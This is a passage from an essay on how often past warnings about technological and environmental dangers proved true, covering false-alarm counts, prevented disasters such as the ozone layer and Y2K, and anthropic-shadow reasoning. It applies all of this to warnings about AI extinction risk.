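When the weights are probabilities of this kind, the ordinary average is the right one. This person's estimate would fall below 0.1% only if they gave the species class less than about a 1.5% chance of being the right guide. No weighting of the five averages can give more than 6.7%, so anyone who starts from these classes and puts the risk at 10% or 50% needs either a narrower class, such as humans alone, or strong evidence about AI itself.

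## What systematic counts of warnings found

Scott Alexander doubted that anyone had shown whether false alarms outnumber ignored dangers. Several researchers have tried to count, mostly using warnings about health and the environment. One team checked 88 supposed false alarms and accepted only four as real false alarms. A sociologist who started from a different list judged 13 of 31 warnings false. The researchers were counting different things, so these results do not contradict each other.

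### The 88 alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a suspected danger before the science is certain. Its critics say it leads to rules against dangers that do not exist, and they have published many examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner collected and checked those examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner updated the work in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, for the European Environment Agency's 2013 report.

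The researchers searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation.

The researchers classed a case as a "regulatory false positive" if it met two conditions. Regulators must have suspected a danger and acted to reduce it, for instance with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence must also have given "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67%, that the danger did not exist. The researchers looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and then at journal articles. If expert bodies disagreed, the researchers usually rejected the claim that the alarm was false.

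| Verdict | Reason | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | People or nature were exposed to a real hazard | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | Regulators took no action | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critics overlooked another harm | 7 | Nuclear power |
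| Trade-off | Reducing one danger would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which prevent botulism |
| False positive | The case met both conditions | 4 | Saccharin |

### The four accepted cases

The 1976 swine flu programme did the most harm of the four. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Major epidemics also seemed to come every 11 years, most recently in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and as far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing one. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, about 200 million people, and said he would "gamble on the side of caution".

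The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the authorities suspended the programme in December because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. The syndrome affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme and probably about as much again on the lawsuits that followed.

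Officials had in effect relied on a reference class with a base rate of 100%. But the class contained only a few strains, and earlier strains that died out may well have gone unnoticed, so the record would have looked much the same even if most new strains were harmless. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible and that it was virtually impossible to know the virus would not return. But their account suggests that officials had some reason for doubt, because a British trial on six volunteers and an American study of monkeys had both suggested that the virus was mild. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, though others feared that distributing it would then take too long.

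Southern corn leaf blight, a fungus, badly damaged American maize in 1970. The US Department of Agriculture expected another disaster in 1971 and decided to have more maize planted. The blight returned but was much milder, probably because of the weather. As with swine flu, the hazard existed, but officials overestimated how bad it would get. A reasonable forecast of this kind can still fail, so we can learn less about the forecasters' judgement from its failure than from the discovery that a feared chemical was harmless all along.

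The other two cases involved food. In 1977 the United States began requiring a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it does not have this effect in humans. The mistake with food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, was refusing to approve uses of it. In 1968 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no new uses until the 1980s, when expert reviews had found the food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner call the refusal a mistake only with respect to consumers, because they could not rule out risks to workers.

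### What 4 in 88 measures

The 88 cases are complaints by critics, and the researchers upheld four of them, or 4.5%. This is not the share of all warnings that were false. To work out how often regulators act on false alarms, the researchers would also need to know how many warnings regulators acted on and how many mistakes the critics missed.

Suppose regulators acted on 1,000 warnings. If critics complained about every mistake, the four upheld complaints mean 0.4% of these actions were mistaken. If critics noticed only one mistake in 25, 10% were. Critics may well have missed many mistakes, since people rarely learn that a banned chemical was harmless, a point Maynard made about the agency's 2001 report.

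The share of complaints upheld also depends on what one does with the undecided and unregulated cases.

| Treatment of the cases | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 88, as published | 4 of 88 | 4.5% |
| Leave out the undecided cases | 4 of 56 | 7% |
| Leave out the undecided and unregulated cases | 4 of 45 | 9% |
| Compare false positives with real risks only | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| Leave out the undecided cases and count unregulated alarms as false | 15 of 56 | 27% |
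| Count both undecided and unregulated cases as false | 47 of 88 | 53% |

The unregulated cases include one of the best-known false alarms of recent decades, the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. It began with a 1998 study of 12 children. Large studies later found no link, but by then vaccination rates in Britain had fallen. Hansen and Tickner do not count it as a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but it belongs in a count of how often warnings are false. The unregulated cases also include a real hazard, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections, so 27% is too high.

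The undecided cases are harder to interpret. Scientists can rarely show that something is harmless, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. By that standard, a false alarm about a chemical could remain undecided indefinitely. But the undecided group also includes mad cow disease, which the European Environment Agency counted as a real hazard in its 2001 report. The 53% figure is therefore an extreme that holds only if every undecided warning was groundless.

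The study is more useful for checking the critics' claims. Nearly a third of the alarms they called false or excessive were about real risks, including acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer. A list of failed alarms compiled by someone arguing against precaution may therefore contain many errors, such as James Lewis's claim that a 2019 forecast of a deadly pandemic had failed.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner add that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, meaning real dangers that regulators failed to act on. They have no count of false negatives to support this comparison, because the agency's two reports are collections of selected cases.

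Regulators might seldom act on a false alarm because they must often satisfy courts and justify the expense, and they expect the affected industry to fight back. If they act only on strong evidence, few of their actions will be mistaken, even if most of the warnings they receive are false. In the invented history of 1,000 technologies, people gave 18 true warnings and 98 false ones. If regulators acted on nine of the true warnings and one of the false ones, 90% of their actions would be justified, although only 16% of the warnings were true. So even a complete count of mistaken regulations could not show how often warnings are right.

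### A dispute over what counts as real

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the idea of such a count excellent but objected to how the researchers carried it out. In his view, they labelled many highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. Sometimes they relied on the lack of a known safe level of exposure, and in other cases they treated a statistical association with disease as a known cause or regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. For dioxin, they accepted assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the danger was real. Cox argued that such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

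The published list gives him some support. For example, it classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA regards it as generally safe.

The researchers replied to Cox in 2007. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that their judgements are partly subjective and that others might count a different number of false positives. But they say that they made their method transparent so that others could repeat it, and that they are confident in their main findings because they examined so many cases. Examining many cases is a weak defence against this objection, because a criterion that errs in one direction will keep doing so however many cases they examine.

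Even if Cox is right, many of the disputed cases would become undecided rather than false. If half of the 28 real risks moved to the undecided group, the published figure would still be 4 false alarms in 88 cases, but false alarms would rise from 13% to 22% of the cases classed as either real or false.

### True and false health warnings from 1948 to 1971

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, came closer to measuring the precision of warnings. In his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), he examined 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, including warnings about the pesticide DDT, fluoride in drinking water, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. He took them from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of more than 40 public controversies about technology.

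Lawless could not have picked all his cases to fit their outcomes, as sceptics or their opponents can when they compile lists today, because many were still in dispute when he chose them. Mazur judged each warning with 30 to 50 years of hindsight, on the view that scientists usually come to agree about a hazard given enough time. He recognised that experts' politics can influence their verdicts on a technology, and that critics might call his own verdicts political too.

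According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, a magazine from the book's own publisher, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, a precision of 58%. Even if the 31 cases had been a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 41% to 74%. Still, this record is far from the sceptics' view that alarms nearly always prove false.

Health warnings as a whole probably had lower precision than the ones Lawless collected, because he collected controversies that had become prominent, and a warning that experts quickly refuted was less likely to become one. His collection also leaves out technologies that alarmed nobody, so it cannot show the base rate of danger or the recall of warnings.

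Mazur next looked for early signs that separated true warnings from false ones, and the clearest was the source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing conventional research at an orthodox institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Clarke and Eddy could not have made this comparison, because their cases included no false warnings.

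To express the result as a likelihood ratio, suppose scientists gave 16 of the warnings, of which 13 were true, and other people gave 15, of which 5 were true. These numbers are invented but fit his totals. Scientists would then have given 72% of the true warnings and 23% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3. With that ratio, learning that a warning came from ordinary scientific research would raise the probability that it is true from 50% to about 76%.

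Warnings that appeared in isolation were also more likely to be true than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats. But Resources reports that the amount and style of coverage made no difference. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be valid as those with routine coverage. Landau-Taylor and Lewis stress the public's appetite for frightening stories, which may explain why some warnings spread, but heavy coverage in these cases did not indicate that a warning was false.

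With only 31 cases and several features to compare, some of these patterns could be due to chance. They also have important exceptions. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about DDT, was a writer and not a research scientist, and her book came out soon after other health scares. Her warning would have scored badly on both source and timing, yet DDT did harm wildlife.

The two studies also disagree about some of the same alarms. Hansen and Tickner's list of 88 cites Mazur as a source for seven alleged false alarms, but they accepted none of the seven as false. For instance, Mazur describes the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as false, while Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided. Part of the gap between 13 in 31 and 4 in 88 therefore comes from different standards of proof for calling an alarm false.

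### A random sample of risks

In both counts, the researchers started from cases that someone had already picked out as a controversy or a mistake. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, chose their sampling frame, the full list from which they drew a sample, more carefully. They wanted to know whether Europe or the United States was more cautious about risks. Earlier writers had reached opposite conclusions by looking at a few prominent cases or a single industry.

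The researchers gathered every list of risks they could find in studies of public opinion and in official rankings since 1970, which gave 11,992 entries from 252 sources. They removed entries that concerned other parts of the world or were too vague to study, along with a few that were not really risks, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. They then merged duplicates, such as "policework" and "being a policeman", and drew 100 risks at random from the remaining 2,878.

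Two researchers independently scored whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules on each of the 100 randomly sampled risks in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference, only some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990. Writers could make either side look stricter by choosing famous cases, and they could easily support opposite conclusions about warnings in the same way.

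The researchers acknowledge that the frame has limits. Most of the lists came from academic studies in English, and the team had no complete list of the world's risks to compare them with. The study also does not show how often warnings are true, because Hammitt and colleagues compared how strict the rules were without judging whether each risk was real or recording when people became aware of it. Adding that information for the same 100 risks would give a better estimate of precision than either of the earlier counts, but the frame would still omit dangers that had not worried anyone enough to be listed.

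A random sample of this size would also contain very few risks that could cause a catastrophe. If one risk in 100 were that severe, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 37% of the time. A researcher interested in catastrophes would have to group the risks by severity and sample the worst ones more heavily.

### The missing dataset of technology warnings

Since 2023, people who worry about AI have called for a dataset of past predictions that a new technology would lead to catastrophe. One proposal was to spend up to $20,000 on researchers who could compile it within about two months. They would record whether people working on each technology had thought it dangerous, and whether each warning could have withstood scrutiny at the time. Nobody appears to have published such a dataset by late 2026.

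A systematic count of past warnings would take a lot of work. Hammitt and colleagues needed a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants for about a year to assemble and organise their list, and another year to categorise the risks and score the sample. Researchers who know how a prediction turned out may also find it hard to judge how convincing it was at the time.

Some predictions would be difficult to score. Around 2005, campaigners warned of arms races in molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom. They expected the technology within about ten years and wanted severe international restrictions on it. Some people who took this danger seriously later joined the movement concerned with AI risk, so sceptics have good reason to bring it up. The predicted date was wrong because the engineering proved far too hard. Since nobody built the machines, nobody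 found out whether they would have been dangerous. The failure is therefore good evidence about forecasts of how fast a technology will arrive, but little evidence about what happens if one does.

### Applying the counts to AI

Nearly all the counted warnings were about illness, injury or pollution, and none of the hazards caused human extinction. Mazur's 58% is the share of warnings that identified a real threat to health, however small. Using that figure as a prior for extinction by AI would be a mistake, as would using 4 in 88 as the chance that the warnings about AI are false.

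The early signs of a true warning are somewhat more useful, because they concern how a warning arises rather than its subject. The warnings about AI in autumn 2026 fit them only partly. Hinton and Russell are scientists, but they have often given their warnings in interviews and public statements, and Hubinger gave his 10% figure in a post on X. These warnings also came amid much other alarming news about AI. An ordinary research paper reporting dangerous behaviour in an AI system would fit the pattern better, though it would support a much narrower claim than extinction.

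Hansen and Tickner also argue that acting on a false alarm usually does limited harm. The four mistakes mainly cost money, though the swine flu vaccine also caused deaths and illness. They had some benefits too, as the United States set up a national disease monitoring system and worries about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. Hansen and Tickner point out that mistakes do less damage when people have alternatives, as they did with saccharin and irradiated food. Whether restrictions on AI would do as little harm depends on how strict they were and what people had to give up. The count is a poor guide to this because it covers only health and environmental rules, and so excludes the coercive population policies that followed Ehrlich's alarm.

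Both studies also needed decades of later evidence, and even then Hansen and Tickner left 32 of their 88 cases undecided. By their standard, the extinction warnings of 2026 would also be undecided today.

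## How to count disasters that were prevented

If people believe a true warning and remove the danger, the warning often looks like a false alarm afterwards, because the disaster didn't happen.

Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and a real one would cause a disaster 80% of the time if nobody acted. If nobody acts and no disaster follows, the probability that the danger was real falls to about 17%. But if people take precautions that cut the chance of disaster from a real danger to 5%, and no disaster follows, the probability falls only to about 49%. In that case, the lack of a disaster is almost no evidence that the warning was false.

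To judge a warning that led to precautions, one has to estimate what would have happened without them. One can check whether other researchers confirmed the mechanism independently of the forecast, and whether places that took no precautions suffered, as they should have if the danger was real. Near misses are also useful evidence, because precautions are rarely complete and a real danger usually does some damage before or despite them. The precautions must also have come early enough to make the difference.

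### The ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere, 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of it. CFCs are so stable that they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine, which reacts with ozone:

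$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \to ClO + O_2}, \qquad \mathrm{ClO + O \to Cl + O_2}$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200. (At ground-level pressure, 100 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick.) The ozone hole, as this became known, is a region of thin ozone (Mongabay, *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming*, 2021). Two years later, instruments on research aircraft flown into the hole showed that chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose where ozone fell, which confirmed that chlorine was responsible. Molina and Rowland's warning understated the danger because they had not predicted the hole, which depends on further reactions on icy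 clouds.

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and later tightened its limits into a phase-out. Every country has since ratified the treaty, which covers 96 chemicals, according to Lab Online's *CFC ban gave Earth a chance against global warming*. CFCs remain in the air for 50 to 100 years, and their concentration peaked only around 2000. By then the damage was measurable well beyond Antarctica. NASA Earth Observatory puts the ozone loss in middle latitudes at 5 to 6%.

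All countries share one ozone layer, so scientists could not compare countries with and without the Montreal Protocol. They had to use models to estimate what would have happened without it. A team led by Paul Newman at NASA simulated a world in which CFC emissions kept growing at about 3% a year. By 2065, average global ozone in the simulation fell below 110 Dobson units, about a third of its 1980 level, according to NASA's *A World Without The Montreal Protocol*. Richard Stolarski, a member of the team, cautioned that the quantities "may not be absolutely correct", according to Live Science's *Earth's Future*.

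In 2021 Paul Young of Lancaster University and his colleagues added the effect on plants. ScienceAlert reports that in their model the ozone layer collapsed worldwide by the 2040s, and the tropics had lost 60% of their ozone by 2100. The extra ultraviolet radiation stunted plants, which then absorbed far less carbon. According to Scientific American, this would have added about 0.8°C of warming by the end of the century, on top of 1.7°C from the CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

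These simulations probably exaggerate what the treaty achieved. Growth of 3% a year from 1987 to 2065 multiplies emissions tenfold, and people probably wouldn't have allowed this while the ozone disappeared. The United States had already banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Ehrlich also made the mistake of projecting a harmful trend without allowing for people's reactions. But the hole opened at the emission levels of the 1980s, and CFCs accumulate, so it would have grown even if emissions had stayed flat. The ozone layer is therefore a strong case of a prevented disaster, though nobody knows how large the disaster would have been.

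### The year 2000 computer bug

Both sides of the dispute over AI cite the year 2000 bug, or Y2K. Sceptics use it as a standard example of a technological panic. *Y2K*, a forum post about AI alignment, claims it as a success, because much critical infrastructure failed in tests before the bug could do harm.

Many programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so they would read 2000 as 1900. A program that compared two dates to check whether a card had expired, for example, could then get the wrong answer. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recounts that in 1992 an infant class for four-year-olds invited a 104-year-old woman to join because her record gave her year of birth as "88". People feared that many such errors would happen at once and cut off power, water and access to bank accounts.

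The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for Y2K. Estimates of worldwide spending range from about $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to $500 billion. When the date came, hundreds of computers failed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists delayed payments to American hospitals, double-billing by credit card companies and a fault in a spy satellite system. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. The committee found no serious disruption anywhere, but added that companies and governments had no incentive to report their failures. A worse case came to light later in Sheffield, England, where a date error in a hospital computer had given more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

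Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, argues that the repairs prevented much worse failures. His best evidence comes from tests. In 1997 the car maker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999. The security system locked the doors, and nobody could get in or out. A related fault had already shut down an aluminium plant on the last day of 1996, because its control system could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. The sudden shutdown damaged the plant's equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about this in time to override the same software. The fault did not come from two-digit years, but it shows that a date error could stop a factory.

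The economist John Quiggin had argued in 1999 that the danger from the Y2K bug was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on the bug was wasted and that most organisations could have waited and fixed systems when they failed. Italy's official committee on the bug first met in February 1999. One British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, yet both countries came through about as well as Britain. Small firms and schools that had done nothing also reported few problems. Quiggin adds that much of this was foreseeable. Gartner Group consultants had predicted that 35% of the failures would occur during 1999, so a year without any critical failure was a good reason to expect few in 2000.

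Defenders of the repairs have several answers. The Senate committee thought that late starters had done more work in the last two months than anyone realised, helped by tools and experience from countries that had started early. Some operators turned their clocks back or switched to manual control. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that developing countries depended less on computers. Quiggin replies that Italy had plenty of computers, and that if it could cheaply copy other countries' solutions, Australia should have done the same.

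Italy benefited from fixes made for other countries, because a software company that corrected its product for American customers corrected it for Italian ones too. So the comparison cannot show what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything, but it suggests that the countries that spent the most could have spent much less.

The more extreme Y2K forecasts depended on embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3% of these chips to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The predicted collapse of basic services was therefore probably a false alarm, although the bug was real and repairs prevented a good deal of disruption. Anyone compiling a record of warnings would have to score the warning of collapse separately from the warning that the bug would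 cause disruption if it wasn't fixed.

### Acid rain

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which form acids that fall in rain, snow or fog. By 1980 scientists suspected that this acid harmed lakes, crops, forests, buildings and people. Some forecasts went much further. In 1981 the German soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich predicted that the first large forests would die within five years and that nobody could save them. The forests survived, but we cannot count this as a prevented disaster because Ulrich, like Ehrlich, had ruled out prevention.

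The US Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 to study acid rain for ten years, and the program ultimately cost about $500 million. Its 1987 interim report found damage in only a small fraction of lakes and streams and projected little change if pollution stayed at the same level. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Report on Acid Rain Hotly Disputed*, the report supported the Reagan administration's opposition to expensive controls, and environmentalists attacked it. The table combines NAPAP's final results, from Reason's *No Pap* (1990) and the Bangor Daily News, with a 1996 assessment described by Hansen and Tickner.

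| Suspected harm | What NAPAP found |
|---|---|
| Crops | No evidence of damage |
| Lakes and streams | 4% of sampled lakes were acidic, mostly because of acid rain |
| Forests | Most showed no known harm, but red spruce at high elevations suffered |
| Buildings | Acid eroded buildings and statues |
| Human health | Acidic particles in the air caused problems for some people |

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky concluded that acid rain posed little or no threat to America's forests, crops, lakes or people. Hansen and Tickner included this claim in their review of 88 alleged false alarms and classed acid rain as a real risk because it had harmed some sensitive mountain forests. They disagree mainly about how much harm makes a warning true. Wildavsky understated the threat to lakes and red spruce. But Hansen and Tickner's standard would count a warning that forests in general were dying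 as true if one type of forest suffered. The Cato Institute's *Acid Rain* calls the damage negligible to modest, which fairly describes most of the table.

Later events confirmed the mechanism. After a 1990 US law forced power stations to cut their sulphur emissions, sulphate in lakes and streams fell. In three American regions, a quarter to a third of the acidic waters recovered, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the mountains between Czechoslovakia and East Germany, where power stations burned brown coal without controls, tens of thousands of hectares of spruce forest died. Pollution there was far heavier than in America, and much of the damage came directly from sulphur dioxide gas, so this is a worst case rather than a guide to what American forests faced. In the United States, the controls repaired modest damage and may have prevented more, but there is little sign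 that they averted a catastrophe.

### Whether population alarms prevented famine

Some defenders of the population alarms say that these, like the warnings about the ozone layer, should count as warnings that helped prevent a disaster, because governments responded with birth control programmes and donors paid for crop research.

The birth control programmes came too late to explain why the famines predicted for the 1970s never happened. Reducing births has little effect on how many people need food in the next few years, and the world's population still grew by nearly 900 million between 1968 and 1980. We can also look at what happened in countries that did not act. Brazil had no national programme to reduce births, yet its fertility fell from about six births per woman in 1960 to well under three by 2000. Such programmes may have sped up the decline in some countries, but fertility was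 also falling without them.

Crop research has a better claim to have prevented a disaster. India came close to mass famine in the mid-1960s, when the monsoon failed two years in a row and the country relied on American grain. New wheat varieties then raised its harvests enormously. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for much of the research, partly out of fear that population would outgrow the food supply, so warnings about food that were earlier and more cautious than Ehrlich's deserve some of the credit. His warning in *The Population Bomb* doesn't, because the research came first. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug began the wheat work in Mexico in 1944, and the best-known new rice variety appeared in 1966, two years before the book.

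### How the counting rule changes the base rate

Suppose historians find 20 past warnings of serious danger. Disaster followed three. After nine others, people did little and nothing happened, so the historians call these false alarms. After the remaining eight, people took expensive precautions and nothing happened. The base rate of real danger among these warnings, which is also their precision, depends on how the historians classify the last eight.

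| Rule for the eight quiet outcomes | Real dangers | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count none as real | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Leave them out | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Count only the three with good evidence of prevention | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Count all as real | 11 of 20 | 55% |

Counting all eight makes warnings unfalsifiable, because no one who persuades people to act can turn out to be wrong. Quiggin saw this problem in managers' incentives before 2000. A manager who recommended thorough repairs risked little, since a quiet New Year would look like proof that the repairs had worked, while one who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure.

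Counting none of the prevented disasters has the opposite fault, because the record of warnings then looks worse as people get better at acting on true ones. If people prevented every real disaster, the measured base rate of true warnings would be zero.

The third rule is better, but the evidence will often be as mixed as it is for Y2K. When it is, historians could estimate the probability that each danger was real instead of classifying it as real or not. If those probabilities averaged 40% across the eight dangers, the expected number of real dangers would rise from three to 6.2, for a base rate of 31%.

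The 15% figure still measures how often disaster follows a warning when people take their usual precautions. It is the wrong figure for deciding whether to take precautions, because past precautions helped keep it low. A sceptic who uses it to argue against precautions for AI is treating the success of earlier precautions as evidence that new ones are unnecessary.

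## Whether survivors can learn from failed predictions of extinction

No one would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction whose date has passed must have been wrong. Some people conclude that this record of failure is no comfort. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, uses this argument against the writer Ryan Briggs, who had pointed out that predictions of the end of the world have always failed. The blogger replies that people can only notice a doomsday that doesn't happen, so for all we know, doomsday preachers may be very good at predicting.

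This is an appeal to anthropic selection. If it succeeds, sceptics lose part of their record.

### The anthropic shadow

The blogger takes the idea from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate how often such events happen partly from the traces they leave on Earth. But an event that had killed all humans, or their ancestors, would have left no scientists to find its traces. Ćirković and colleagues argue that the record therefore omits the worst events and leads people to underestimate how often they happen. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of events that no observers could find in their own recent past.

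Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, Q the probability that humans would survive it, and E the fact that people exist now. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid E) = \frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

One example is a huge volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like the early Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on all of them. The other 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher.

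This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If a type of event always kills everyone, survivors will find no examples of it in their past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates of how likely such events are when those estimates rely on history.

### Two ways to treat survival

The formula is correct, but it gives the chance, for a known level of danger, that survivors will find a catastrophe in their past. People looking back at a failed prediction know what happened and want to estimate the danger.

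Suppose a certain kind of event is either very dangerous, with a 50% chance of causing extinction each time, or nearly safe, with a 0.1% chance. Someone gives the two hypotheses equal priors, and humanity then survives three of these events. The chance of surviving all three is 12.5% if they are dangerous and 99.7% if they are nearly safe. Ordinary conditioning on survival gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.125}{0.5 \times 0.125 + 0.5 \times 0.997} \approx 11\%$$

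as the probability that the events are dangerous. But someone else might say that any observer is bound to find that humanity has survived. Survival then has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. The difference matters for the future. On the first reading, a fourth event has about a 6% chance of killing everyone, and on the second, about 25%.

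The two readings rest on different assumptions about self-location, meaning how people should reason about which observer they are. The first treats people's survival through three events as a fact about the world that could have been otherwise. The second takes this fact for granted. One can justify this by assuming that the universe has so many inhabited planets that some will survive three events under either hypothesis, and that the person reasoning is a random member of the people who live after a third event.

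The second of these assumptions is oddly narrow, because it leaves out everyone who lived earlier. Suppose each planet has one generation before the first event and another of equal size after each event it survives, up to four in all. If we treat ourselves as a random draw from all these people, our chance of being in the fourth generation is 1 in 15 if the events are dangerous and about 1 in 4 if they are nearly safe. Finding ourselves in the fourth generation then lowers the probability that the events are dangerous to about 21%. Another common rule gives extra weight to hypotheses under which more people exist, which brings the figure back to 11%. If only one planet is inhabited, both rules give 11%. So survival is evidence of safety under all of these assumptions except the narrowest.

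### Thomas's case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that survivors can learn from their own survival by ordinary conditioning. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations in which a supervolcano could have ended life, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no such danger. Both know Earth's history. Jill would have been around to see Earth destroyed, so she can treat its survival as ordinary evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack has the same evidence, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. That difference has no bearing on volcanoes, so Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill. Thomas thinks it doesn't matter that Jack could not have seen a fatal eruption in Earth's past, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have.

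People who believe in the shadow often compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Someone who catches only long fish with it has learned little about the short ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no short fish, even though she could not have caught one. Thomas thinks Jack's position is like the second case, because humanity's survival for so many generations is evidence about eruptions even before Jack looks at the rocks.

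We can use his argument to see what happens to the factor of 5.5. Suppose people have survived 11 periods with one eruption, and they know that they have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. They want to compare a true rate of one eruption every two periods with a true rate of one every 11, the frequency they observed.

| | If the rate is 1 in 2 | If the rate is 1 in 11 | Which rate it favours |
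|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people survive 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower, by about 280 to 1 |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | The higher, by about 4 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 0.05% | 3.9% | The lower, by about 72 to 1 |

The anthropic shadow is the effect in the second row. Survivors usually see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, so the eruption they did see points towards a higher rate. But their survival points much more strongly towards a lower one. With a long enough record, the two effects cancel and the best estimate is close to the observed frequency. Thomas says people who find a large shadow have counted the shadow effect and neglected the evidence from survival.

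A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* made a similar point. Suppose someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads, a blue tile may turn red. People whose tile is still blue will have seen fewer heads than average, but they should still estimate the bias by counting heads. The blogger replied that extinction is more like an assassin who kills everyone about to get too many heads, so only people with low counts remain. The commenter asked why learning that you are alive should differ from learning that your tile is blue. The blogger answered that people can see their tile turn red, but can't observe their own extinction. This is true, but it only restates the difference between Jack and Jill, and Thomas has given a reason to think that difference doesn't matter.

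A better reply draws on rival theories of self-location. Thomas assumes that people should normally match their confidence to the known chances, as they would with a coin, and he accepts that this is controversial. Some philosophers instead imagine someone who does not know which person they are. On their view, when this person learns their identity, worlds with few people become more probable, because someone in a small group is more likely to be any particular member of it. This leads to the doomsday argument that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise we would be surprisingly early in its history. The same effect raised the figure from 11% to 21% in the example with many planets.

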